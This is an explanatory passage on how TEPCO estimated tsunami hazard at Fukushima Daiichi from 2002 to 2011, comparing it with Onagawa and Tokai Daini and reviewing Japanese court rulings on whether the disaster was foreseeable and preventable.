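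The 2002 method is deterministic and has four main steps:

1. Divide the sea floor off eastern Japan into eight segments, and give each one a maximum earthquake based on a historical event there.
2. Build a fault model for each event and check that it reproduces the heights that the historical tsunami reached.
3. Vary the fault's position, direction and other parameters within reasonable limits, and simulate a tsunami for each variation.
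4. Take the variation that produces the highest water at the plant as the design tsunami, and confirm that it exceeds the largest tsunami on record.

The variations in the third step allow for errors in the fault model, the calculation and the sea-floor map. On average they make the design tsunami about twice as high as the largest historical one near the site. TEPCO's staff took this to mean the method was conservative. But it doubles only the largest tsunami on record, so where that was 3 m, the design height is about 6 m.

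The method included no earthquake source along the trench off Fukushima. Synolakis and Kânoğlu point out that the JSCE's document does not discuss how to design for a coast with no known sources nearby. For Fukushima Daiichi, the worst event the method included was a magnitude 7.5 earthquake off Shioyazaki, on the same prefecture's coast, which gave a tsunami height of 5.4 to 5.7 m.

They consider it incomprehensible that the assumed magnitude was not at least 8.2. An earthquake of magnitude 8.2 releases about 11 times as much energy as one of 7.5. The Japanese seismologist Masataka Ando had argued from evidence in the Nankai Trough that great earthquakes on one plate boundary vary in size, so the latest need not be the largest possible. They say good practice for nuclear plants is therefore to assume that the largest inferred event can happen anywhere along the coast.

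A TEPCO spokesman told the Associated Press in March 2011 that the largest magnitude used in the company's model was 8.6. The figure probably refers to an earthquake further north, since TEPCO also simulated the 1611 Sanriku tsunami and found it lower at the plant than the Shioyazaki one. The same article says that TEPCO's engineers left out all earthquakes before 1896. The 1611 simulation contradicts that claim, but the article accurately quotes a 2007 paper, two of whose authors worked for TEPCO, which advised excluding old records that appeared unreliable. That rule is more likely to exclude older records.

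### Small increases after 2002

The 5.7 m estimate put the design water level above the ground where the seawater pumps stood. TEPCO raised the pump motors by 20 cm and sealed openings in buildings. It says it reported the results to the government, which approved them in March 2002. Carnegie Endowment's *Why Fukushima Was Preventable* (2012), by James Acton and Mark Hibbs, says the regulator, the Nuclear and Industrial Safety Agency (NISA), neither reviewed the analysis nor updated the licence. By both accounts, the licence still gave 3.122 m. Strictly, that remained the plant's design basis until the accident, although TEPCO argues that its later figures were effectively the design criteria.

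| Year | Height at Fukushima Daiichi | Event behind it | Change at the plant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1966 | 3.122 m | Chile 1960, gauge reading at Onahama | Basis of the licence |
| 1994 | 3.5 m | Chile 1960, simulated | None |
| 2002 | 5.4–5.7 m | Earthquake off Shioyazaki, varied by the 2002 method | Pump motors raised 20 cm, openings sealed |
| 2007 | about 5 m | Fukushima Prefecture's disaster-planning model | None |
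| 2008 | 4.7 m | Ibaraki Prefecture's disaster-planning model | None |
| 2009 | 5.4–6.1 m | As in 2002, with new sea-floor and tide data | Further work on the pump motors |

The two prefectures' models gave lower tsunami heights than TEPCO's own estimate, and the company treated them as confirmation. They were weak evidence, because the prefectures had chosen the earthquakes in their models for evacuation and disaster planning, probably from much the same catalogue TEPCO used.

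In November 2010, after an earthquake in Chile that February, a TEPCO engineer presented a further study at a symposium. It gave a height of 5.7 m, including 1.3 m of tide, although TEPCO had already calculated 6.1 m in 2009. Synolakis and Kânoğlu sharply criticize the study. It found nearly the same height for a magnitude 9.5 earthquake off Chile as for a magnitude 7.5 one just offshore, and it appears to have stopped at the shoreline without estimating how far the water would climb. It considered only one distant source, although others around the Pacific could send waves up to three times as high as the 2010 Chilean earthquake did. Its finest grid had 20 m cells, too coarse to show the detail of a harbour about 535 by 685 m. Modellers had used 2 m cells for a similar harbour in Greece that same year. The coarse grid mattered far less than the omission of a large nearby earthquake.

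### The probabilistic trial of 2006

TEPCO also tried the probabilistic method on its own coast. The JSCE had begun developing such a method in 2003. In July 2006, TEPCO staff presented a trial hazard curve for the Fukushima site at an international nuclear engineering conference.

Reuters reported in March 2011 that the paper gave a roughly 10% chance of a tsunami testing or overrunning the plant's defences within 50 years, on its most conservative assumptions. That is about 1 in 475 a year, about twenty times the 1 in 10,000 that engineers often want for a nuclear plant. Less conservative branches of the logic tree would have given lower rates.

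According to TEPCO, the trial was meant to verify whether the new method could be applied. The company did not use the results because the method drew on polls of experts, which spread the estimates over a wide range, and nobody had settled how to use such estimates in practice. The wide range made it hard to choose a wall height, but it was also evidence that the 5.7 m figure, which TEPCO regarded as having ample margin, was uncertain.

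### The calculations of 2008

New guidelines in 2006 required nuclear plants to stay safe even in a tsunami that was extremely rare but reasonable to suppose, though they did not define how rare. NISA ordered utilities to check existing plants against the guidelines, so TEPCO had to decide what to do about two pieces of evidence that the 2002 method left out.

In July 2002 the Headquarters for Earthquake Research Promotion, the government body that publishes long-term earthquake forecasts, said that an earthquake of about magnitude 8.2 could happen anywhere along the trench from Sanriku to Boso, the peninsula east of Tokyo. That included the stretch off Fukushima, where none was on record and for which the Headquarters supplied no fault model. In 2008 TEPCO's civil engineers took the model of the 1896 Sanriku earthquake, with a magnitude of 8.3, and moved it south. The calculated tsunami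 reached 8.4 to 10.2 m in front of the plant's intakes and up to 15.7 m on the south side of the area around Units 1 to 4.

The other was Satake's work on Jogan. In October 2008 he gave TEPCO a draft of his paper with two fault models that fitted the sand deposits on the Sendai and Ishinomaki plains. TEPCO ran both models in December. Its 2012 report gives heights of about 7.8 to 8.9 m in front of the intakes, a range that covers both Fukushima Daiichi and its sister plant Fukushima Daini, 12 km to the south. Synolakis and Kânoğlu give 8.7 to 9.2 m. Neither account explains the difference, but both ranges are well above 6.1 m.

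TEPCO's staff later said they had regarded the trial results as "unrealistic", according to the company's *Fukushima Nuclear Accident Analysis Report (Summary Attachment)* (2012). They shared the common belief that the plates off Fukushima moved mainly by creep. TEPCO had some support from the government's Central Disaster Prevention Council, which had also left out the stretch off Fukushima in 2006 because it planned for earthquakes known to repeat. But that rule was better suited to evacuation planning than to a plant that had to withstand extremely rare events. The Associated Press reported that satellite positioning data published over the previous decade had shown the plates to be strongly stuck together.

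### Why 8.4, 10.2 and 15.7 metres describe one tsunami

People often quote the 2008 results as either "about 10 metres" or "15.7 metres". Both figures come from the same simulated earthquake, but they are for different quantities at different locations.

The lower range, 8.4 to 10.2 m, is the height of the water at the shoreline. It varies because the breakwaters and the sea floor focus the wave unevenly along the front of the plant. The 15.7 m is the flood height where the water has run up onto the site. Moving water can climb above its height at the shore because its speed carries it uphill. Water moving at 10 m per second, a speed that surveyors estimated for the flood on Okushiri in 1993, has enough energy to rise about 5 m if it loses none to friction. A wave that hits a steep face can also pile up to more than twice its original height.

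The depth of the flood is a third measure. Water at 15.7 m would be 5.7 m deep on ground at 10 m.

Smaller differences between the figures come from the reference levels used. A height of 15.7 m above O.P. is about 15.0 m above mean sea level in Tokyo Bay. The Carnegie Endowment gives the licence figure as 3.1 m above mean sea level, but TEPCO measured it from O.P., so it was about 2.4 m above Tokyo's mean. Estimates also differ in how much tide they include. Tide made up 1.3 m of the 5.7 m presented in 2010.

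| Case | Water level at the shoreline | Flood height around Units 1–4 |
|---|---|---|
| TEPCO's working design height, 2009 | 5.4–6.1 m | Not expected to reach the 10 m ground |
| Jogan fault models, December 2008 | 7.8–8.9 m (TEPCO) or 8.7–9.2 m (Synolakis and Kânoğlu) | Not given |
| 1896 earthquake moved off Fukushima, 2008 | 8.4–10.2 m | Up to 15.7 m |
| Tsunami of 11 March 2011 | about 13 m | 11.5–15.5 m, locally 16–17 m |

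The flood height simulated in 2008 was thus close to the actual height, even though the assumed earthquake was much smaller than magnitude 9 and the simulated water at the shoreline was about 3 m too low. The match was partly a coincidence, but the simulation correctly showed water several metres deep around the reactor buildings.

A tsunami of the height estimated for Jogan, 9 m, could have flooded the buildings even though they stood on ground at 10 m. At Fukushima Daini in 2011, the water was about 9 m high at the shoreline, yet it ran up a road and flooded part of the ground at 12 m. Even if a Jogan-sized tsunami had not reached the buildings at Fukushima Daiichi, it would have stood 4 to 5 m deep over the ground where the seawater pumps were.

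The tsunami reached 13 m at Fukushima Daiichi and 9 m at the neighbouring plant. TEPCO attributes the difference to two wave peaks, from areas of large slip off Miyagi and off Fukushima, which arrived together at Fukushima Daiichi but not at its neighbour. The Carnegie Endowment instead says that waves reflected from the land reinforced later ones. Synolakis and Kânoğlu reject that account because it would require fairly regular waves striking vertical walls, and they suspect that the shape of the sea floor or the land was responsible. Whatever the cause, the height at any one site depended on details that no one could have known in advance, which is a reason to add a larger margin to the estimate.

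### From the civil engineers to the regulator

TEPCO's civil engineers showed the results to Sakae Muto, the deputy head of the nuclear division, and Masao Yoshida, the manager responsible for tsunami safety, on 10 June 2008. Muto asked for more work on the hazard and on ways to reduce the height of the flood. At a second meeting, on 31 July, the engineers described an offshore breakwater that would cost tens of billions of yen, take about four years to build and lower the water at the pumps by only 1 to 2 m. A longer breakwater, combined with a wall several metres high on the ground where the buildings stood, could keep the flood away from the reactors. But a breakwater might reflect a larger wave towards neighbouring towns.

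The managers decided to keep the 2002 method for the time being and ask the JSCE how to treat earthquakes along the trench. They would act once the society had produced clear rules. TEPCO consulted several specialists that year. One thought the company should include an earthquake off Fukushima in the safety check because he could not rule it out. Another called it a difficult question. A member of the government's earthquake headquarters said TEPCO could take countermeasures or ignore the forecast, but needed positive evidence to ignore it, and suggested looking for tsunami deposits along the Fukushima coast.

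TEPCO made its formal request to the society in June 2009, eleven months after the meeting, and added the Jogan question to it. The society's work ran until March 2012. In December 2010 TEPCO planned internally to submit the final safety check, including the tsunami assessment, between fiscal 2011 and about fiscal 2015. A breakwater would have taken four years, so one started after the society's answer could not have been ready before 2016. Even one approved in July 2008 would not have been ready until mid-2012, too late to save the plant from the March 2011 tsunami.

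Smaller changes could have been much quicker. Synolakis and Kânoğlu estimate that generators placed 6 m above the plant's ground level would probably have survived, at a cost of hundreds of thousands of dollars. The Carnegie Endowment lists watertight rooms for the generators and batteries as another option. TEPCO's account of the two meetings in 2008 mentions only measures to keep the sea out.

The search for deposits ran from November 2009 to March 2010, according to the timeline in TEPCO's *Background concerning the Evaluation of Safety of Wave Sources*. Surveyors found Jogan sand up to a height of about 4 m in northern Fukushima and none in the south, between Tomioka and Iwaki. TEPCO concluded that the results did not fit Satake's fault models and that the source needed further study.

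But here, as elsewhere on the coast, finding no tsunami sand is only weak evidence that the sea stayed out. Suppose TEPCO thought there was a 50% chance that the Jogan flood had covered the southern lowlands, and that half of all flooded places keep no recognisable sand. Finding none would then reduce the chance of a flood to 33%. There was no sand to find at the plant itself because the site was a cliff about 30 m high in 869, as a seismologist quoted by the *Wall Street Journal* pointed out. TEPCO later lowered the ground, and its new height was what mattered in 2011.

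Accounts differ on when the regulator heard about the new figures. TEPCO says it explained the Jogan results to NISA in August and September 2009 and presented both sets of calculations on 7 March 2011, four days before the tsunami. The Carnegie Endowment says the 2008 simulations reached NISA only on 7 March, and Synolakis and Kânoğlu say the same of the 6.1 m figure. The accounts are consistent if NISA had seen the Jogan figures earlier but not the 15.7 m figure. According to TEPCO, NISA said on 7 March that it might issue an instruction later but did not order immediate work.

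In June 2012 TEPCO maintained that nobody could have imagined such a tsunami. By October it had admitted that its planning was insufficient and that it had feared having to shut the plant down until new safety measures were in place, as AFP's *Japan's TEPCO admits downplaying tsunami risk* (2012) reports.

### Onagawa

Onagawa, Tohoku Electric's nuclear plant north-east of Sendai, was the closest plant to the source of the 2011 tsunami, and the wave there was about as high as at Fukushima Daiichi. In 1968 an in-house committee of civil engineers asked local people about past tsunamis and concluded, from those of 1896 and 1933, that the likely maximum at the site was about 3 m. The committee also considered the tsunamis of 869 and 1611, although it did not know how high either had been there. It set the ground level at 14.8 m, almost five times the estimate.

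Tohoku Electric revised its tsunami estimate for Onagawa twice. Before applying for a second reactor in 1987, it investigated traces of the Jogan tsunami on the Sendai Plain and simulated the 1611 tsunami, which gave a height of 9.1 m at the site. In 2002 the JSCE's new method gave 13.6 m, based on earthquakes of magnitude 8.3 and 8.6 off Sanriku. The ground, at 14.8 m, had been 11.8 m above the original estimate of 3 m, but was only 5.7 m above the second and 1.2 m above the third. If the committee had set the ground height from the original estimate with the margin used at Fukushima, the ground would have been at about 10 m, 3.6 m below the 2002 estimate.

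The March 2011 earthquake lowered the whole Onagawa site by 1 m, to 13.8 m. Synolakis and Kânoğlu put the wave at about 13 m, which left a margin of 80 cm, but TEPCO's table gives 13.8 m, which leaves no margin. The main flood did not reach the buildings, but water entered a reactor building's basement through a seawater conduit. When the sea drew back, the intake pump was dry for several minutes, but water left in the pipes maintained cooling. One of the five external power lines survived. According to the text of Synolakis and Kânoğlu's paper, only two of the eight emergency generators survived, but their table lists two as damaged, which fits better with a plant that came through almost unscathed.

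The committee showed foresight in deciding to build high, because it allowed for two tsunamis whose height it could not measure. But 14.8 m was not a prediction, and a wave 10% higher would have topped the lowered ground. Geography also helped. People around Onagawa remembered tsunamis that had killed thousands along their coast, and the historical record included large earthquakes nearby, which the 2002 method used. The method's estimate was within about 5% of the actual wave height at Onagawa but less than half of it at Fukushima Daiichi. The close match at Onagawa was partly accidental, because the method had assumed earthquakes much smaller than magnitude 9.

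In its 2012 report, TEPCO compares Fukushima Daiichi with Onagawa to argue that its site was not unreasonably low. Relative to the design tsunami from the 2002 method, the buildings at Fukushima Daiichi had a margin of 39% of their ground height, against 8% at Onagawa. The arithmetic is right, but the 39% depends on a design tsunami of 6.1 m, and the company's own calculations from 2008 would have left no margin. The International Atomic Energy Agency's team had already reported in June 2011 that the tsunami hazard "for several sites was underestimated", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Japan underestimated tsunami threat at Fukushima, U.N. experts say* (2011).

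At Tokai Daini, a plant about 100 km south of Fukushima Daiichi, Ibaraki Prefecture's model raised the design height from 4.9 m to 5.7 m. The same model had given 4.7 m at Fukushima Daiichi, where TEPCO saw no need to act. Tokai's owner built the wall around its seawater pumps higher, to 6.1 m, and finished it on 9 March 2011. Two days later, the water at the pumps reached about 5.4 m. Two of the plant's three emergency generators survived and powered the reactor's cooling after all outside power lines failed.

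## Whether the 2011 tsunami was foreseeable

In July 2012 a commission appointed by the Diet, Japan's parliament, called the Fukushima accident a man-made disaster that "could and should have been foreseen and prevented". In June 2025 the Tokyo High Court decided that TEPCO's former executives could not reasonably have predicted the tsunami. The commission and the court considered much the same facts but answered different questions.

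Arguments about foreseeability usually conflate three questions: whether anyone knew that a tsunami far above 6 m was possible, whether the evidence was strong enough to require action, and whether action begun in 2008 or 2009 would have prevented the meltdowns. The possibility was known. Whether the evidence required action depends on the standard applied, and whether action would have prevented the meltdowns depends on which measure one assumes TEPCO would have taken.

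### A known possibility

In 2002, the government's earthquake headquarters estimated a roughly 20% chance of a magnitude 8 earthquake within 30 years near the trench, somewhere between Sanriku and Boso. TEPCO calculated in 2008 that the resulting tsunami could reach 15.7 m. The Diet commission found that TEPCO and the regulators had known since 2006 that a tsunami reaching the level of the site could cut off all power. Nobody had forecast a magnitude 9 earthquake off Fukushima, but the ground around Units 1 to 4 stood at 10 m, so the smaller earthquake that had been forecast could also have flooded the plant.

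Hindsight hardly affects this answer, because the documents date from before the accident, but it does affect which documents people remember. Besides the trial calculation of 15.7 m, there were two prefectural estimates of about 5 m, and nobody seems to have counted how many other plant owners had alarming trial calculations that no tsunami has since borne out. James Acton and Mark Hibbs of the Carnegie Endowment cite a list of twelve tsunamis since 1498 that exceeded 10 m somewhere in or around Japan. Maximum heights like these often come from the inlet where the water rose highest, so the list is weak evidence about the straight shore at Fukushima. Acton and Hibbs concede that warning signs are much easier to spot afterwards, and write only that international best practice "might" have revealed the scale of the danger.

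### How strong the evidence was

The inquiries mostly explained why nobody acted. The Diet commission blamed collusion between the government, the regulators and TEPCO. According to TRT World, it also blamed a culture of "reflexive obedience". That explanation is weaker, since the owners of Onagawa and Tokai Daini worked in the same culture and built higher. Acton and Hibbs found that the regulator, NISA, was not independent of the officials who promoted nuclear power, that the industry focused on shaking and gave other hazards too little attention, and that nuclear officials were unwilling to take advice from outside their field. The International Atomic Energy Agency's 2015 report pointed to a misguided faith in safety and unclear responsibilities among regulators.

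None of this shows that the evidence required action, and many specialists doubted the 2002 forecast. It rested on three earthquakes in four centuries, in 1611, 1677 and 1896. Some seismologists thought two of the three were of a different kind, and some thought the sea floor off Fukushima differed in relevant ways from the sea floor further north. In March 2003 the headquarters itself graded the reliability of both the forecast's location and its probability C, or "slightly low". The civil engineers' method left the source out, and so did the government's disaster council in 2006. But according to a judgment reproduced by MEXT (2026), Japan's education ministry, plaintiffs in one of the later lawsuits argued that many experts on the council's own panel had urged it to include the forecast.

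TEPCO could meet the international safety target without new defences only if it gave the forecast less than about a 5% chance of being right. The forecast was based on three earthquakes in 400 years, or one every 133 years, which gives a 20% chance in 30 years (1 − e^(−30/133)). The stretch of trench is about 800 km long and the assumed rupture 200 km, so an earthquake would occur off any particular part of the coast about once in 530 years. The target for existing reactors is at most one case of severe core damage in 10,000 reactor-years. The 5% threshold assumes that such an earthquake off Fukushima would always lead to core damage. If only half of those earthquakes did, the threshold would be 11%. A grade of C does not mean that the forecast had only a 5% or 11% chance of being right, and it is hard to find anybody who claimed to be that sure it was wrong.

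This arithmetic uses only what was known in 2003, but hindsight can still distort how people see the forecast. The 2011 earthquake only partly vindicated it, though many people treat it as a full vindication. The forecast was right that a large slip near the trench was possible even where none was on record, but the 2011 earthquake was far larger than forecast.

### The Jogan evaluation

TEPCO learned of the evidence from sand deposited by the 869 Jogan tsunami before the public did. Okamura recounts that his institute submitted its results in the spring of 2010 to the earthquake headquarters, which spent about a year evaluating earthquakes along the whole trench. The headquarters was due to announce the result in April 2011. Kunihiko Shimazaki, the seismologist who led the work, later testified that the panel had planned to publish on 9 March, two days before the tsunami, but officials postponed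 this to brief utilities and local governments first. On 3 March, TEPCO had asked ministry officials to soften the passage on Jogan.

The April date is a weak defence of TEPCO, because the company had already run the Jogan fault models in December 2008. It is a better defence of the towns. Okamura thinks local governments probably could not take active measures before the headquarters issued its final evaluation. His group had presented its work at academic meetings, in newspapers and on television, and in a few public lectures to small audiences in Miyagi, but this did not change how the region prepared.

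He regrets the delay and still thinks the information might have reduced the damage somewhat, though he grants that defences would have taken time. But he does not think researchers should announce whatever they suspect. After the disaster, the media readily reported researchers' opinions before anyone had investigated them properly, and preferred reports of larger tsunamis. If surveys later contradict such reports, the public will stop trusting the field. Governments had been reluctant to assume large earthquakes without firm evidence. They now wanted to know the worst possible one, which geology cannot determine, so they may end up planning for needlessly large disasters.

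Okamura proposes that officials issue a brief, objective assessment whenever research points to a previously unknown danger of serious damage, then complete the full evaluation. This seems right for evacuation, where acting on a false alarm does fairly little harm. A provisional notice in mid-2010 that floods like the one of 869 had recurred about every 500 years would have given a town enough information to redraw its evacuation map.

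### What would have kept the reactors cool

The Supreme Court answered the question of prevention on 17 June 2022, in four suits by about 3,700 residents against the state, according to the Associated Press' *Japan top court*. The judgment, the Supreme Court of Japan's *2021 (Ju) 342*, turned on what would have happened if the industry minister had ordered TEPCO to prepare for the 2002 forecast. The majority reasoned in four steps:

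1. Before the accident, Japanese plants protected themselves from tsunamis by keeping the sea off the site, so TEPCO would have built a sea wall.
2. It would have designed the wall for the tsunami it calculated in 2008, which the majority accepted as a reasonable estimate with a sufficient margin.
3. That tsunami topped the 10 m ground only from the south-east and left water no more than about 2.6 m deep near the main buildings. The wall would therefore have mainly protected the south-east side.
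4. The real tsunami also came over the east side and stood up to 5.5 m deep, so the wall would probably not have kept it out.

The last step is sound if the earlier ones are, but the third makes little allowance for a designer who adds a safety margin. In the 2008 simulation, the water on the east side reached at least 8.4 m, not far below ground level. A designer who multiplied that by 1.5, the safety factor that standards apply to earthquake shaking, would have wanted a wall to about 12.6 m there too. The real wave was about 13 m high at the shore and would probably still have come over the wall, but in smaller volume.

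The larger dispute is over the first step, because a wall was not the only possible protection. Justice Kanno, who concurred, wrote that no expert seemed to have seriously argued before 2011 for adding other measures to a wall, and that no expert knowledge at the time showed that watertight rooms were reliable. He compared the case to a hospital that lacks a treatment no other hospital has adopted. Less than four weeks later, in a suit against TEPCO's executives, the Tokyo District Court found that workers had already made rooms watertight in parts of the Fukushima plant and at other utilities' plants, according to The Asahi Shimbun's *‘Angry’ court ruling blasts former TEPCO execs’ inaction* (2022). The presiding judge had visited the site, the first in any of the Fukushima cases to do so.

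Acton and Hibbs support the district court's view. European plants had strengthened their protection after a flood at Blayais in France in 1999, and Japanese operators knew about it. At Tokai Daini, workers had finished sealing the pipe openings in one of two pump pits when the tsunami came. The sealed pit stayed dry, and the other flooded. Kanno is probably right that no Japanese utility relied on sealing as its main defence, but the residents' case required it only in addition to the wall.

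The choice of watertight doors partly reflects hindsight, because everyone now knows which rooms flooded. Moving the generators alone would not have been enough, since the water also swamped the switchgear that distributes power, most of the batteries and the seawater pumps. TEPCO would have had to protect or replace all of these in the 31 months between the July 2008 meeting and the tsunami, which was probably enough time. In April 2011 Chubu Electric began preparing to build an 18 m sea wall at Hamaoka and expected to finish by the end of 2012, about 20 months later, although it was working with an urgency that nobody in the industry felt in 2008.

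Shutting the reactors down would have been the surest measure, because fuel that has cooled for months produces far less heat. At Unit 4, where all the fuel was in the storage pool, workers added no water for more than eight days and the fuel stayed covered. Kanno himself mentions suspending operation until the wall was complete as a possible response, but the majority did not consider it. Oddly, a later order could have worked better than an earlier one. If the wall had taken four years, as TEPCO's engineers estimated for a breakwater, reactors shut down by a 2006 order would have been running again by March 2011 behind a wall that was too low, while a 2009 order would have kept them shut down when the tsunami came.

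### What the courts decided

Japanese law makes a nuclear operator pay for damage regardless of fault, so TEPCO has repeatedly had to compensate evacuees who sued. The contested cases concern the state and TEPCO's executives.

Four of the first five district courts to rule on the state's liability found its failure to regulate unlawful (Shimizu 2018). The Chiba court disagreed, stressing that regulators have limited resources and must have some discretion in using them. On appeal, the Sendai High Court held in September 2020 that the minister could have foreseen a tsunami higher than the site by the end of 2002 and should have acted by the end of 2006. But four months later the Tokyo High Court held that the state could not have foreseen it, because the 2002 forecast did not agree with the civil engineers' method (Jiji Press, *福島第1原発事故、国の責任否定 津波予見できず*, 2021).

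The Supreme Court majority did not decide whether the tsunami was foreseeable, although some reports say it found the tsunami unforeseeable. CNIC's *Supreme Court Ruling Rejects National Government Responsibility for Fukushima Evacuees*, which sides with the plaintiffs, criticizes this omission. The majority ruled instead on whether the accident could have been prevented, and lower courts have followed. The Osaka High Court found in December 2024 that officials could have predicted a tsunami of about 15.7 m but that flooding was probably unavoidable, Jiji Press reported.

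On 22 January 2026 the Supreme Court dismissed the appeals in nine more group suits in which high courts had cleared the state, according to *The State of Fukushima's Recovery 15 Years after 3/11*, a Nippon.com overview. On 2 September the Osaka District Court ordered TEPCO to pay about 90 million yen in a suit by 221 evacuees, according to Xinhua. It rejected their claim against the state, reasoning that regulation would hardly have prevented the accident. On 28 October the Tokyo District Court also rejected a claim against the state and ordered TEPCO to pay 212 plaintiffs a total of about 63 million yen, according to Caixin's *福岛核事故15年后东电公司再遭判赔 废炉作业仍棘手* (2026).

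The only criminal case concerned more than 40 hospital patients who died after the evacuation. Prosecutors twice declined to bring charges, but a citizens' panel forced a trial of the former chairman, Tsunehisa Katsumata, and two former vice presidents, Sakae Muto and Ichiro Takekuro. The Tokyo District Court acquitted all three in September 2019. The judges treated a shutdown as the only measure certain to have prevented the accident, and held that the 2002 forecast was not reliable enough to require the executives to order one. The Tokyo High Court upheld the verdicts in January 2023. Katsumata died in October 2024, which ended his case, and in March 2025 the Supreme Court dismissed the appeal against the other two acquittals.

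In July 2022 the Tokyo District Court ruled for TEPCO's shareholders and ordered Katsumata, Muto, Takekuro and a fourth executive to pay the company 13 trillion yen. The court found that they could have prevented the disaster by taking the available science more seriously (Yamaguchi, 2022, *Japan court holds utility execs liable for Fukushima crisis*). The judges considered the government's forecast "scientifically credible" (JURIST, *Japan high court overturns Fukushima disaster compensation ruling*). The Tokyo High Court overturned the award in June 2025.

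| Decision | Who was on trial or sued | Was the tsunami foreseeable? | Was the accident preventable? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tokyo District Court, September 2019 | Three executives (criminal) | Not firmly enough to require a shutdown | With certainty only by a shutdown | Acquitted, final in 2025 |
| Sendai High Court, September 2020 | State | Yes, by the end of 2002 | Presumed so | Liable |
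| Tokyo High Court, January 2021 | State | No | No | Not liable |
| Supreme Court, June 2022 | State | Not decided | Probably not | Not liable |
| Tokyo District Court, July 2022 | Executives | Yes | Yes | 13 trillion yen |
| Osaka High Court, December 2024 | State | Yes, about 15.7 m | Probably not | Not liable |
| Tokyo High Court, June 2025 | Executives | No | Not the ground of the decision | Award overturned |

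### Foreseeable in law and credible in engineering

Courts decide whether to punish people, or make them pay damages, for failing to act. In a criminal trial, prosecutors must prove beyond reasonable doubt that the danger was definite enough to oblige the defendants to act. In the suits against the state, the failure to regulate must have been "extremely unreasonable" and must have caused the harm. According to the text reproduced by MEXT, one court therefore called the foreseeability low and abstract, even though it accepted that the 2002 forecast had some scientific basis and that calculating a tsunami from it was reasonable. By the arithmetic above, the danger was about 1 in 530 a year, nearly twenty times the international target for severe core damage.

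Justice Miura, the only dissenter in 2022, argued that Japan's technical standards covered extremely rare tsunamis, not just those that established theory could reliably predict, and that regulators had to err on the side of safety when the risk was uncertain. He also criticised the civil engineers' method for leaving out any area with no recorded tsunami.

In another suit, the plaintiffs drew on engineering practice to argue that the defendants needed to foresee only the loss of all AC power and of the means of removing heat, whatever caused it. According to MEXT, the defendants replied that this confused legal foreseeability with the assumptions that analysts make in a safety assessment. The distinction is reasonable, because analysts routinely assume failures that they do not expect, and if every assumption created a legal duty, companies would have a reason to stop making them. But it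 also means that an acquittal, or a ruling that the state owes nothing, is poor evidence that the design basis was adequate.

In his Supreme Court concurrence, Justice Kusano considered what would have happened if the earthquake had been only as large as the 2002 forecast. He concluded that the reactors would probably have survived with no new defences. The shaking would have been too weak to cut the outside power lines, and the shallower flood would have spared much of the electrical equipment. Unit 3 would have stayed safe because construction work meant it was drawing power through Unit 2 that day, and Unit 4 because its fuel was in the pool. Kusano wrote that he was "filled with horror" at how much depended on chance, and conceded that this could be a strong reason to find that the state had breached its duty. He could still take these lucky circumstances into account when judging causation,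 but an engineer assessing the plant in 2008 could not have relied on them.

### Who has to prove what

When TEPCO's managers deferred to the civil engineers' society in July 2008, they in effect put the burden of proof on the new evidence. One of the specialists they consulted that year took the opposite view, saying that the company needed positive evidence to ignore the forecast.

The burden of proof also decided cases in court. The Sendai judges presumed that regulation would have prevented the accident, because the residents had described reasonably specific measures and the state had not shown that these would have failed. The Supreme Court rejected that presumption. The side that has to prove what would have happened is likely to lose, because nobody can rerun the accident.

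The argument for leaving the burden of proof on new evidence is that scientists issue many warnings and few come true. Takekuro told the court that "it is difficult to deal with issues that are uncertain and obscure". The Chiba judgment's concern about limited resources is also valid, and Okamura's fear of needlessly large assumptions applies even more to sea walls than to evacuation maps.

A rough calculation suggests that those objections could apply to a breakwater but not to generators on higher ground. If an accident costs the company 13 trillion yen, the amount of the award, and the 2002 forecast has only a 10% chance of being right, the expected loss is about 2.4 billion yen a year, or some 49 billion over 20 years, assuming every such earthquake causes meltdowns. The engineers quoted tens of billions of yen for a breakwater, a similar amount, so managers could reasonably have disagreed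 about building one. Synolakis and Kânoğlu estimated that generators on higher ground would have cost a few hundred thousand dollars. Even with only a one in ten chance of preventing the accident, their expected savings would have exceeded that cost within a year. The 13 trillion yen figure was known only after the accident, but it would have to be many times too high to change the result for the generators.

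It seems best for the burden of proof to depend on the cost of the measure. A credible official warning should be enough to require cheap, quick protection at once, unless the owner can show good reason not to provide it. An expensive wall can wait for more study, but only until a fixed date and with the regulator kept informed. The study TEPCO requested had no such deadline. The committee that would decide included employees of TEPCO and other utilities, and the regulator did not see the 15.7 m tsunami estimate until four days before the tsunami. As at Hamaoka later, the company that would have had to pay for a higher design basis controlled what the regulator saw.

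## What happens inside a plant when the design basis is exceeded

The earthquake and the tsunami of 11 March 2011 both exceeded the design basis of Fukushima Daiichi. The shaking cut the outside power lines, but investigators have not confirmed that it damaged the reactors' safety equipment. The tsunami left five of the six reactors without AC power, which runs the large pumps, within five minutes. The tsunami did more damage partly because it exceeded its design value by a wider margin. The strongest shaking was 26% above the design value, according to *A Probabilistic Risk Assessment Practioner looks at the Great East Japan Earthquake* (Epstein, 2011), while the water was more than twice as high as TEPCO's working design tsunami. Steel and concrete also respond differently to an overload than an electrical room below ground does.

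### Shaking and flooding

Engineers usually design a plant's important structures to stay elastic in the design earthquake, meaning they bend and return to their original shape. This leaves reserve strength. In an invented example, the rules limit the stress in a steel pipe support to two-thirds of the level at which steel stretches permanently, which gives a margin of 1.5. Delivered steel is usually stronger than the specified minimum, say by 15%. Once the support stretches, it absorbs energy, and the shaking reverses before the metal tears, which might add another 40%. Multiplying these factors gives a support that can survive about 2.4 times the design shaking.

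Supports vary in strength, so analysts draw a fragility curve, which plots the chance of failure against the load. If a support has a 50% chance of failing at 2.4 times the design shaking, and a typical spread in strength, its chance of failing is about 1% at the design level, 12% at 1.5 times that level and 32% at twice that level. The risk to the plant rises quickly with stronger shaking, but there is no sharp threshold for failure.

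Flooding has a sharper threshold for damage than shaking does. With the ground at 10 m, a flood of 9.9 m would have left the electrical rooms of Units 1 to 4 at Fukushima Daiichi dry, but one a metre higher could run through doors and air inlets into the basements. Reserve strength doesn't stop salt water from short-circuiting a generator. The water also stays after the wave has gone, while shaking stops within minutes.

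The contrast has limits. Identical pumps bolted to the same floor tend to fail at about the same level of shaking, so an earthquake can be a common cause of failure too. Some parts are also brittle. The Atomic Energy Society of Japan attributes most of the losses of outside power lines in 2011 to damage to insulators and similar parts.

After Fukushima, the Japanese government made utilities look for their plants' cliff edges. At Ohi, on the Sea of Japan coast, Kansai Electric Power put the cliff edge for shaking at 1,260 gal, or 1.8 times the design value of 700 gal. (A gal is an acceleration of 1 cm per second squared, and gravity is about 980 gal.) The cliff edge for a tsunami was a height of 11.4 m, and for a loss of all AC power it was a duration of about 16 days.

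### Fukushima Daiichi, 11 to 15 March

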